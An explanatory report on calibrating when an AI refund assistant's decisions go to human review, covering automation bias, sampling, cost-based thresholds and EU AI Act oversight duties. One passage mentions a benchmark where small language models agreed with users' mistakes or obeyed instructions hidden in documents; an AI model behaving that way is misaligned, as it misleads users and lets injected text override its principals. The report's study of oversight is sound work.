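In a blind check, the reviewer sees the request, the order history and the returns policy, but not the assistant's decision or its confidence score. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows how much seeing a model's answers can change the labels. Five workers labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when the workers had not seen them. When other workers saw the suggestions first, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. For the same answers, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

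Agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee correct labels either. The five workers unanimously backed 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked without seeing them, and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so the effect would probably be smaller for refund decisions with a clear rule. Some of the increase may also reflect better labeling, if the suggestions helped the workers notice themes they had missed.

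Experts can also be swayed by an AI system's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on screen. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. The system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

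The experts were still more accurate overall with the system's help. Showing staff the assistant's answer may therefore be a good way to decide refunds but a poor way to measure the assistant's accuracy, because any of its errors that reviewers adopt won't be recorded as errors.

A modest effect of this kind could change the retailer's threshold. Suppose reviewers who see the assistant's answers overlook 10 of its 26 errors at a threshold of 0.80. The measured error rate falls from 3.25% to 2.0%, which is within the 2% tolerance, so the retailer lowers its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. The actual error rate at 0.80 is still 3.25%, over 60% higher than the retailer agreed to accept.

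The design of the review screen can add to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A refund screen with a one-click "approve" button and a form for every change would discourage corrections in the same way.

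Reviewers' expectations also affect how much they check, which is a reason to hide the confidence score as well as the answer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30% of the drafts under review contained errors. When reviewers were told the error rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, whereas all 40 included at least one when reviewers were told the true rate. The paper recommends blind audits of the finished work.

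Blind labels can also be wrong, and the assistant's answers can help reviewers find the mistakes if they see those answers only after recording their own labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled statements in several languages by what they reveal about the speaker, annotators recorded their own judgement before seeing the model's. An expert then reviewed the cases where the two differed and found that the model was sometimes right. For example, it had marked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, while the annotators had missed this.

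The retailer could copy this procedure. A reviewer decides the request without seeing the assistant's decision and saves the result, and the software then compares the two decisions. If they differ, a second reviewer sees both in random order, without knowing which came from the assistant, and settles the case. The second reviewer should also check a random sample of cases where the first reviewer and the assistant agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

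### Choosing which cases to check

Checking every request in this way would be expensive, so the retailer has to take a sample. The simplest method is to give every request the same chance of selection. Software can draw a random number as each request arrives, before anyone knows the assistant's score or whether the customer will complain. Taking the first 1,000 requests, or the ones staff found interesting, would not give a random sample of the period. The sample must include requests below the likely threshold, because otherwise the retailer can't tell whether a lower threshold would be acceptable.

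A random sample has roughly the same mix of requests as the traffic, so it may contain few of the cases that matter most to the decision. If 2% of requests are in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 includes only about 20 of them. Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups (strata), such as languages, refund amounts or bands of confidence scores, and fixes how many to check in each.

Suppose the retailer logs 7,000 requests in two weeks and wants a closer look at the band from 0.90 to 0.95, where its threshold might fall. It checks 400 requests there and fewer in the other bands. Each band has the same error rate as in the original example.

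| Confidence score | Logged requests | Checked cases | Errors found | Requests each checked case represents | Estimated errors in all logged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 2,800 | 300 | 3 | 9.33 | 28 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,400 | 400 | 12 | 3.5 | 42 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 1,400 | 200 | 16 | 7 | 112 |
| Below 0.80 | 1,400 | 100 | 27 | 14 | 378 |

Simply adding up the checked cases gives the wrong answer. Above 0.90, staff found 15 errors in 700 checked cases, or 2.1%, which exceeds the 2% tolerance. But the riskier of the two bands makes up more than half of those cases and only a third of the actual traffic above 0.90. To correct for this, the retailer weights each band's error rate *e<sub>h</sub>* by the band's number of logged requests *N<sub>h</sub>*, and adds up the bands above the threshold:

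$$\text{selective error rate}=\frac{\sum_h N_h\,e_h}{\sum_h N_h}=\frac{28+42}{2{,}800+1{,}400}\approx 1.7\%$$

This matches the rate from the simple random sample, so a threshold of 0.90 is still acceptable. Weighting can also raise the estimated error rate. Across all four bands, the unweighted rate is 5.8% (58 errors in 1,000) and the weighted rate is 8% (560 in 7,000).

Stratification makes the estimate more precise for the band that gets extra checks and less precise for the bands that lose them. One more error below 0.80 would add 14 to the estimated total, while one more between 0.90 and 0.95 would add 3.5. Reweighting requires a record of how many requests each stratum contained and how many of those requests staff checked. It cannot help with a stratum where staff checked no requests.

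Related cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Kwong and colleagues' first silent trial included 523 kidney observations from only 150 patients, because many children had several scans or two affected kidneys. If one faulty product leads to 50 similar refund requests, the assistant may get all 50 right or all 50 wrong. The retailer should therefore record which checked cases share a customer or a cause.

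### Labels that come late or never

A reviewer can establish the right answer to some requests immediately, for example by comparing two dates to check whether a customer returned an item within 30 days. Other requests require judgement, such as deciding whether a photograph shows damage from delivery or from use. These need a second reader, who should also work blind. The rate at which the two readers disagree roughly indicates how far the retailer can trust its labels.

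Other labels take time to arrive, such as when a bank tells the retailer a month later that a refund claim was fraudulent. If the retailer calculates its error rate at the end of the first period, the rate for the most recent requests will look too low because evidence of errors has not yet arrived. It should give every request the same waiting time and exclude requests from the calculation until that time has passed.

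Some outcomes never appear because the decision prevented them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses software that monitors a self-driving car and either allows a planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement, engineers can often see from what follows whether that was right. If it brakes and the car stops safely, the safe stop does not show whether the car would have been just as safe without braking.

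To label such a case, engineers have to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They first write a rule for when intervention is necessary that doesn't use the monitor's score. They then use the speeds and distances recorded just before the monitor acted to simulate the path the car would have followed. Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer may not be conclusive because it depends on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

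The refund assistant creates the same gap when it refuses a request as suspicious. The warehouse can inspect items returned for a refund, but if a refused customer keeps the item, the retailer never learns whether the claim was honest. The recorded outcomes therefore cover only the requests the assistant granted. Silent operation prevents the assistant from causing this gap, but staff refusals still cause it. A reviewer has to reconstruct the right answer for refused requests from the evidence available at the time, such as delivery records and photographs.

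Kwong and colleagues' labels had a related weakness. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, which depended partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A model could therefore score well by predicting what surgeons do, even when the surgeons were wrong.

Later corrections can mislead in the same way. GitHub advises teams not to treat every later edit as the truth, and to record who made it and whether it was automatic. If a manager grants a refund as a goodwill gesture after the assistant refused it, the assistant may still have applied the policy correctly. The retailer should also record whether each error was a wrong refusal or a wrong payment. Salako and Muhammad show that records that omit the type of failure can lead to overly optimistic claims about reliability, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

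When live cases have no labels, an organisation can sometimes use older cases that do. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. Their AI system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and each hospital must choose which ones move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. The team ran the system silently on 13,802 X-rays in June and July 2024, and also on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. They used the older X-rays to estimate how many cancers each choice would catch, and the live ones to estimate how much work it would create.

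| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Confirmed cancers caught | Live X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |
| 32 (the team's choice) | 95.9% | 21.6% |

The team did not establish which of the live patients had cancer. It assumed that 1% did, or 138 people, and that the system would catch the same share of them as in the old cases, about 132. With the chosen setting, the system flagged 2,987 live X-rays, which leaves 2,855 false alarms among the 13,664 people assumed not to have cancer. The estimated specificity, the share of people without cancer whose X-rays the system does not flag, is therefore

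$$1-\frac{2{,}987-132}{13{,}664}\approx 79.1\%$$

The specificity estimate depends little on the assumed cancer rate, because cancers are rare. It stays between 78.7% and 79.9% with an assumed rate of 0.5% or 2%. The number of missed cancers is much less certain, ranging from about 3 to about 11 under the same two assumptions. The study also reports that 99.95% of the patients whose X-rays did not get priority would be free of cancer, but with a 1% cancer rate, a system that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

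The old cases were also not fully representative, because the team excluded cancers where the original radiologist had reported no abnormality. The 95.9% therefore does not show how well the system finds cancers that people miss. Bramley and colleagues describe their result as calibration, not independent validation, because they chose the setting and measured its performance on the same data. A retailer could similarly estimate workload from live logs and use old refund disputes to estimate the share of errors caught. This is a reasonable way to choose a provisional threshold, but the disputes would leave out every error that nobody noticed.

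### How long the period should last

Published silent trials vary greatly in length and in how many cases they collect.

| Study | Silent period | Live cases | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwong and colleagues (first trial) | August to December 2020 | 523 kidney observations, 150 patients | Later surgery |
| Bramley and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 13,802 X-rays | Assumed cancer rate and older confirmed cancers |
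| Great Ormond Street Hospital | January to June 2024 | 1,052 admissions | Actual length of stay |

The third study, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026), describes a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay in the London hospital for up to three days or for longer. The model's accuracy was 88% on the test set and about 78% in six months of silent operation. Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the test, but the share of short stays the model correctly identified fell from 79% to 70%, and the share of long stays fell from 91% to 82%. One possible reason is that the team assumed the diagnosis codes in its old records were available on the first day, but some live admissions may not have had them yet.

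The hospital had between 142 and 218 admissions a month. In a month with 142, chance would typically move the measured accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Six months of data were therefore enough to detect a drop of ten points, but a gradual decline of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The refund assistant handles as many requests in two or three days as this model did in six months.

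An organisation should therefore set the length of the first period by a minimum number of checked cases and a list of conditions those cases must cover. A minimum number alone is not enough, because the retailer could collect 1,000 requests on a Monday and Tuesday and learn nothing about weekends. AWS recommends two to four weeks of monitoring, which would cover weekends, but even four weeks would yield only about 160 admissions at Great Ormond Street.

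For the retailer, the conditions might include each language, each major product line, high-value refunds and the days after a sale. If it receives 10 Spanish requests a day, staff need 20 days to label 200, even if they check every one. Kwong and colleagues' first trial lasted five months but included only one observation from a child over five. That may not matter for a tool meant for infants, but a hospital that wanted to use it on older children would have no baseline for them.

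The first period should still last at least one full cycle of any weekly, month-end or other regular pattern that affects the cases, because some conditions only occur at certain times. The retailer must then wait for late labels. The Manchester trial covered two summer months. Chest infections are more common in winter, so the system might flag a larger share of X-rays in those months than the 21.6% the hospitals planned for.

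The retailer should set these minimums before the period starts, because a team that can stop whenever the results look good is likely to stop after a lucky run. The team should also record any change to the assistant during the period. If the software stored the original inputs, the team can rerun the changed assistant on them, but it needs new cases to test a repair developed on the old ones.

Some conditions will not occur during a first period of any practical length. A retailer that launches in March, for example, will not see post-Christmas returns until January. It can set a threshold for ordinary requests before then, and send the post-Christmas returns to staff until it has checked enough of them to set a threshold for those too.

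## Turning the baseline into a threshold

To set a threshold, the retailer needs both a table of error rates and a goal. The goal may be the lowest total cost, an error rate the retailer can tolerate, or a workload its staff can manage, and each leads to a different rule. If every error costs about the same, all three rules can give a threshold of 0.90 for the refund assistant, but they give different thresholds once some errors cost much more than others.

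### The cost rule

Suppose that a review costs the retailer €4 in staff time and a wrong decision costs €100 on average. If the assistant has a chance *r* of getting a request wrong, handling that request without review costs 100*r* euros on average. The assistant should decide alone when that is less than the cost of a review:

$$100\,r<4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r<4\%$$

This reasoning is much older than current AI systems. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers in a design for a machine that reads printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding which cases a machine should reject, now called Chow's rule.

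When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, the assistant was wrong 3% of the time. Letting one of these requests through without review costs €3 on average and reviewing it costs €4, so the assistant should handle them alone. Between 0.80 and 0.90 it was wrong 8% of the time, so a person should check those requests. The table shows the daily cost of each possible threshold at 500 requests a day, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

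| Threshold | Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Cost of unreviewed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 0 | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| 0.80 | 100 | €400 | €1,300 | €1,700 |
| 0.90 | 200 | €800 | €500 | €1,300 |
| 0.95 | 300 | €1,200 | €200 | €1,400 |
| Review everything | 500 | €2,000 | €0 | €2,000 |

If the retailer took the assistant's stated confidence at face value, it would set the threshold at 0.96, because only scores above that imply less than a 4% chance of error. Staff would then review the whole band from 0.90 to 0.95 and part of the band above it, which would cost at least €100 a day more than a threshold of 0.90. With an overconfident assistant, the same mistake would let through requests that needed review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections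 when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The rule should therefore use the error rates that staff observed in each band.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 2% of requests wrong, sending a request to a person costs €4 for the review plus an average of €2 for the reviewer's errors. The limit rises to 6%. In general, if *h* is the cost of a review, *C* the cost of an error and *e* the reviewers' error rate, the assistant should decide alone when

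$$r<\frac{h}{C}+e$$

The threshold stays at 0.90, because 8% is still above the limit. But if reviewers were wrong more than 4% of the time, the limit would rise above 8% and the assistant should also handle the band from 0.80 to 0.90. Worse reviewers therefore justify more automation, although training them might be a better response. The calculation should use their error rate on the requests they would receive, which is probably higher than their average because requests that are hard for the assistant may also be hard for people.

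### The tolerance rule

Under the tolerance rule, the threshold is the lowest value that keeps the selective error rate within the tolerance, with some margin because observed rates are estimates. In the refund table, that value was 0.90 for a tolerance of 2% and 0.80 for a tolerance of 4%.

A 4% tolerance is much looser than the 4% limit from the cost rule, because the tolerance applies to the average of everything the assistant handles alone, while the limit applies to each band of requests separately. A threshold of 0.80 meets the tolerance, but by the cost rule, leaving the 0.80–0.90 band unreviewed wastes €400 a day.

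Because the tolerance applies to an average, a low error rate on easy requests can offset a higher one on hard requests. Suppose the top band had contained 1,500 checked requests instead of 400, with the same 1% error rate. The selective error rate at 0.80 would be 37 in 1,900, or 1.9%. A retailer with a 2% tolerance could then stop reviewing the band from 0.80 to 0.90, even though the assistant was no better at those requests.

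The tolerance rule is useful because the retailer doesn't need to put a price on an error. The retailer may have no good estimate of what it loses when it wrongly refuses a customer who never complains or comes back. A maximum error rate is also easier to write into a contract.

### The capacity rule

If staff can review 200 of the 500 daily requests, the threshold must be the score that 40% of requests fall below, which is 0.90. This rule uses no labels, so it would give the same threshold if the assistant made twice as many errors.

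A fixed threshold also doesn't guarantee a fixed workload. If a sale brings in 800 requests a day with the usual mix of scores, 320 fall below 0.90. The retailer can let a queue build up or lower the threshold until only 200 a day need review. Lowering it would let 120 requests a day skip review, all from the band where the assistant is wrong 8% of the time. The queue may be better for customers whose requests can wait a day.

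Teams should treat review capacity as a maximum, not a target. In the cost table, the first 100 reviews a day save €2,300 and the next 100 save €400, but another 100 would cost €100 more than they saved. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that if staff first review the cases with the largest expected saving, each extra review saves no more than the one before it. A retailer with spare reviewers should therefore stop at 200 reviews a day and give those reviewers other work, such as blind checks of requests that the assistant handled alone.

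### When errors have different costs

The cost of an error may vary widely around the €100 average. Suppose that 90% of requests are for ordinary items, where an error costs €40, and 10% are for expensive items, where it costs €640. The average is still €100. If the assistant's error rate in each band is the same for both kinds of item, the cost rule gives two very different limits.

| | Ordinary items | Expensive items |
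|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 450 | 50 |
| Cost of an error | €40 | €640 |
| Highest acceptable chance of error | 10% | 0.6% |
| Result | Threshold of 0.80 | Review everything |
| Reviews a day | 90 | 50 |

This policy costs about €1,030 a day, compared with €1,300 for a single threshold of 0.90, and needs 60 fewer reviews. But the selective error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.25%, which exceeds a 2% tolerance. The retailer could meet the tolerance by moving the threshold for ordinary items back to 0.90 and still reviewing every expensive one, but that would require 230 reviews a day, and its staff can manage only 200.

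The reason for the tolerance determines which rule should take priority. If a contract or law sets the tolerance, the retailer has to hire more reviewers or find another way to comply. If the retailer chose 2% as a rough guide to acceptable losses, it should replace that figure with a monetary limit. Separate thresholds allow more errors than the single threshold, but they reduce the average loss per unreviewed request from €1.67 to €1.30.

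Different costs also change the order in which staff should review requests. Reviewing an expensive item scored from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents an average loss of €19.20, compared with €10.80 for an ordinary item scored below 0.80. Staff who are short of time should review the expensive item first, even though its confidence score is higher.

The type of error can matter as much as the sum involved. *Sem-Detect*, the detector of AI-written peer reviews, initially misclassified 35% of human-written reviews as polished by AI, but only 0.7% as fully AI-written. The second mistake is much more serious because it amounts to accusing the reviewer of having AI write the review. The retailer likewise needs separate error rates for wrong payments and wrong refusals, and enough checked cases of each kind to estimate both.

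### Two thresholds

When wrong payments and wrong refusals have different costs, the retailer may need two thresholds on a single probability. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is entitled to a refund. Suppose that a wrong payment costs €20, a wrong refusal costs €100, and a review by a perfect reviewer costs €4. The assistant should grant the refund without review if the expected loss from a wrong payment is below €4, and refuse it without review if the expected loss from a wrong refusal is below €4:

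$$20(1-p)<4\;\Rightarrow\;p>0.80\qquad\qquad 100\,p<4\;\Rightarrow\;p<0.04$$

The assistant can grant a refund at 80% confidence but needs 96% confidence to refuse one. A person decides every case that meets neither threshold. As with the single threshold, these percentages refer to how often the assistant is right, so the retailer needs separate tables of results for grants and refusals.

The middle zone shrinks as reviews become more expensive. Once a review costs more than about €17, it is never worthwhile and a single cut remains. *GLiDE* gives that cut as the cost of a wrong "yes" divided by the combined cost of a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". Here it is 20/120, so without reviewers the assistant should grant any refund that is at least 17% likely to be due. The familiar 50% cut is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

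Nyckel's *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, the documentation for a commercial classification tool, uses two thresholds differently. In its example, the software acts automatically on inputs that score at least 0.90, sends those scoring from 0.60 up to 0.90 to a person, and treats anything lower as uncertain. The lowest range is meant for inputs that fit none of the tool's categories.

For the refund assistant, such a zone makes sense only if the software can do something better with a request than send it to a reviewer. If the photograph is too blurred to read, for example, a reviewer can't decide the case either, so the software should ask the customer for another photograph. But the score doesn't distinguish a blurred photograph from a difficult claim. Requests scored below 0.80 are also the ones where a review saves the most, so rejecting them automatically would be costly.

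### Actions that need more than a score

Confidence alone is a poor basis for routing actions that are very costly or impossible to undo. If a wrong decision would cost €40,000, the cost rule with a perfect reviewer allows an error rate of only 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The retailer saw 4 errors in 400 requests in its safest band, which is far from enough evidence to show such a low rate. The score would also have to distinguish a 99.99% chance of being right from a 99.9% chance, which is impossible if the model outputs its confidence in whole percentages.

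A confidence score also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. The assistant may be just as confident when it wrongly refuses €2,000 as when it wrongly refuses €20. Expected cost treats a rare disaster as equivalent to many small losses, which is reasonable only for a retailer that can absorb the disaster.

Sending these cases to a single reviewer may not be enough. If reviewers get 2% of them wrong, the formula above gives a limit of 2.01%. The assistant is wrong 1% of the time in its top band, so under the cost rule it would handle that band alone. The rule assigns each case to either the person or the assistant, whichever is more accurate. The retailer could instead require both to reach the same answer independently. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only about one request in 5,000. They disagree on about 3% of requests, which can go to a second reviewer.

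The retailer should therefore sort requests by action before it looks at the score. Refunds above a set amount and decisions to close a customer's account would always go to a person, and the threshold would apply to the rest. The retailer can also make some actions easier to reverse, for example by having the assistant hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel any mistakes they notice.

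### Is a more elaborate risk model worth it?

The cost rule needs an estimate of each case's chance of error, and a more elaborate model than a table of confidence bands could provide it. Yu and colleagues compared such a model with plain confidence on data from the Columbia River in the United States, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A classifier used weather and river measurements to predict whether the water was above that temperature on each day of the migration season, and a policy decided which predictions a person should check.

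In the main scenario, missing a warm day is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and a false alarm is as bad as doing 3. If the classifier predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so the limit is 1/100, or 1%. If it predicts a warm day, the limit is 1/3, or 33%.

One policy applied Chow's rule to the classifier's own probabilities. The other used a separate model trained to estimate the chance of error from six groups of signals, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement among its component models, and how unusual the day's measurements were. The results below cover 1,208 days from 2015 onwards and use the cost of one review as the unit.

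| Policy | AUROC for finding errors | Share of days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule on plain confidence | 0.869 | 31% | 0.416 |
| Learned model of risk | 0.889 | 44% | 0.567 |

The learned model ranked errors slightly better but cost more. One likely reason is that it had to estimate risks close to the 1% limit from only 1,195 training days, about 98 of which had errors. A small overestimate near that limit sends many safe days to review. The study also included a policy with no reviewers that moved the classifier's cutoff to reflect the unequal costs. It cost 0.596 a day, only slightly more than the learned model with its reviews, whereas leaving the cutoff at 50% cost about 2.6.

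The advantage of plain confidence depended on good calibration. When Yu and colleagues tried a deliberately overconfident classifier, Chow's rule had a cost of 1.478, compared with 0.566 for the learned model. The learned model also had a lower cost for six of 13 ordinary classifiers. Much of its benefit seems to come from correcting the confidence scores, since it did about as well on average as a simple rescaling that used the same labelled days and took the predicted answer into account. The test days also came from the same river as the training days. At ten other measuring stations, Chow's rule never had the lowest cost.

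The result has other limits. The costs were illustrative, and the task was easy enough that a model given only the month was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the classifier. The reviewers were simulated and, in the main comparison, always right. When reviewers were right only 90% of the time, reviewing the days that the learned model selected lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, because the classifier was right on 93% of those days. The policy had selected many of them because a miss would have a high cost, not because an error was likely.

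The result is therefore weak support for using a language model's stated confidence directly, since that is often badly calibrated. It better supports correcting the scores before building anything more complicated. The refund table already corrects them simply, by replacing each score with the observed error rate in its band. The retailer should pay for a separate risk model only if that model lowers costs on later cases that weren't used to build it.

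### Default thresholds in product documentation

Vendors often suggest round numbers as starting points. Nyckel recommends higher thresholds for uses where a wrong prediction costs more. If the scores were perfectly calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes, each threshold would minimise costs at only one ratio of error cost to review cost. A threshold of 0.95, for example, accepts up to a 5% chance of error, which minimises costs only if an error costs 20 times as much as a review.

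| Nyckel's examples | Suggested threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Medical triage, legal review, action on fraud | 0.95 | 20 |
| Content moderation, financial routing | 0.90 | 10 |
| Routing support tickets, classifying documents | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| Tagging products, filtering recommendations | 0.75 | 4 |
| Choosing social media posts, exploratory analysis | 0.60 or none | 2.5 |

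These ratios look low. An error in the refund example costs as much as 25 reviews, so even Nyckel's threshold for medical triage would be too lenient for refunds if the scores were calibrated. A mistake in medical triage could cost far more than 20 reviews. Nyckel doesn't explain how it chose its thresholds, so they show only what one vendor recommends. The refund assistant's threshold of 0.90 matches one of them only because the assistant happens to be underconfident in that range.

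Nyckel does tell users to start cautiously and adjust the thresholds to their own traffic, but its suggestion to lower the threshold if too many correct predictions go to review could mislead. A high share of correct answers in the review queue is normal when errors are expensive. In the refund example, the assistant is right on 92% of the requests with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90, and reviewing them still saves €4 each.

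### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations also have legal duties when they set thresholds. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review also lists credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A retailer's refund assistant probably falls outside these fields, but the same retailer's tool for screening job applicants would probably fall within them.

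The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing of a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, and may include testing in real-world conditions under separate rules. The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must also manage risks throughout the system's life and consider data collected after launch.

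The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with oversight measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. Before launch, the provider must identify these measures and either build them in or specify them for the organisation that will use the system. The people overseeing it must be able to notice malfunctions, reverse or ignore an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations.

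Neither article sets a maximum error rate, a confidence score or a share of cases that people must review. Article 14 therefore seems to allow a system to handle most cases alone if the risks are low enough and people can still monitor and reverse its decisions. But a review queue is unlikely to be enough on its own, because staff who see only low-scoring cases have little chance of noticing that the system has started to make mistakes on high-scoring ones.

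For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whatever the system's confidence. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

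### Can a threshold learned after launch count as defined beforehand?

A duty to define thresholds in advance seems to conflict with learning them from live cases. The London breast-screening study shows why live cases are needed: thresholds set on historical data would have led to the recall of at least twice as many women as the first human reader recalled. A provider that fixed its confidence threshold before launch and never changed it could comply with the letter of Article 9 and still have a badly placed threshold.

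The conflict is smaller if "probabilistic thresholds" means the standard a system has to meet in its tests, such as an error rate of at most 2% among unreviewed cases. This report calls that standard a tolerance, and only the confidence score that achieves it has to wait for live data. Article 9 doesn't define the phrase, so this reading is plausible but not certain, though it fits the duty to keep reviewing risks after launch, which would make little sense if every number had to stay fixed.

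The Act's rules for systems that continue to learn support the same approach. A substantial modification of a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for changes in a system that adapts automatically after launch, if the provider determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the technical documentation to describe the changes.

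A provider could use this as a model for threshold changes, but the comparison is imperfect. The exception covers systems that adapt automatically, whereas a manager who types in a new threshold each month is changing the system by hand. The provider would also need to have planned the change in some detail, since a general intention to adjust the threshold based on experience would hardly count as determining the change in advance.

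The safest approach is to learn the threshold during silent operation, so that the baseline can be part of pre-launch testing. If that isn't practical, the system can start with full human review, which fixes the initial threshold in advance, and operate with less review only as a written rule allows.

For the job-screening tool, that rule could specify a 2% tolerance for wrongly rejected applicants, the method for checking answers, the minimum number of checked cases and the lowest threshold the employer may choose. It could also require a return to full review if the error rate exceeds the tolerance. The provider could write and test the rule before launch, and each employer could apply it to its own applicants. A provider that launched without such a rule and chose an acceptable error rate after seeing the results would have a much weaker case.

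## What a few labelled cases can do

The retailer based its threshold on 1,000 checked requests, but many organisations have far fewer when they start. Suppose the retailer opens a shop in another country, where staff have checked only ten of the assistant's decisions. They can still fit a threshold by trying every possible value on those ten cases and keeping the one that works best. "Best" may mean the lowest cost, the lowest threshold within the tolerance or, in much of the research, the highest value of a summary measure such as F1.

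Suppose the assistant got eight of the ten requests right, all with scores of 0.88 or more, and two wrong, with scores of 0.71 and 0.84. Any threshold above 0.84 and up to 0.88 sends both errors to staff and lets all eight correct decisions through. The ten cases can't show which value in that range is best, so the retailer might choose the midpoint, 0.86.

### Why so few can be enough

Ten labelled cases are far too few to learn which kinds of request are difficult for the assistant. But the assistant's confidence scores may already rank the new shop's requests well, even if they are all a little too high or too low. If so, the retailer has to estimate only one number, the score below which a person should review the request.

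Suppose an update makes the assistant more confident without changing its decisions or the order of its scores. Requests that used to score 0.80 now score 0.90. If the retailer keeps its threshold at 0.90, the assistant handles 80% of requests alone instead of 60%, and its selective error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.25%. The retailer can fix this without labels by raising the threshold until 60% of requests pass again. It needs labels if the requests have changed, because the top 60% may then contain more errors than before.

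There is good evidence that a ranking of cases can carry over to a new setting better than a threshold does. In the London breast-screening study, the ranking still worked but the old thresholds did not. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a simple probe to detect from a video model's internal state whether the model had seen enough to answer a question. The probe still ranked cases usefully on families of videos it was not trained on.

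Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, measured both kinds of transfer. Eight language models marked the names of entities such as diseases, chemicals and genes in biomedical texts, and a separate scorer estimated whether each marked name was correct. The team trained the scorer on three collections of texts, used the same collections to set a threshold for 95% precision (a 5% error tolerance), and applied both to a fourth collection. The scorer's average AUROC was 0.85 on the unfamiliar collections, compared with 0.91 on new documents from familiar ones. But the error rate above the threshold averaged 9%, nearly twice the tolerance.

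Even that average makes the results look better than they were. The error rate was 23% on one collection and 11% on another. The other two met the tolerance, but on one of them the threshold let through only five names, about 0.1% of the correct ones. A threshold that has moved too high wastes reviewers' time instead of causing errors, so an average error rate doesn't show the problem.

### What ten labels gained

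In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how much ten labels can help. Jev is a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. The team asked it whether small language models had failed in particular ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886 over 31 benchmarks.

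A high score from Jev is a sign of failure, so it flags the cases above its threshold. The team judged thresholds by F1, which depends on the failures it flags (*TP*), the false alarms (*FP*) and the failures it misses (*FN*):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. Fitting the threshold on ten labelled cases raised it to 0.793. Two-fold cross-validation, which fits a threshold on one half of each benchmark, tests it on the other half and then swaps the halves, gave a median of 0.822. The benchmarks had between 31 and 300 cases, so each half had up to 150. Fitting on ten cases gave about three-quarters of the improvement that cross-validation gave over the 0.5 threshold.

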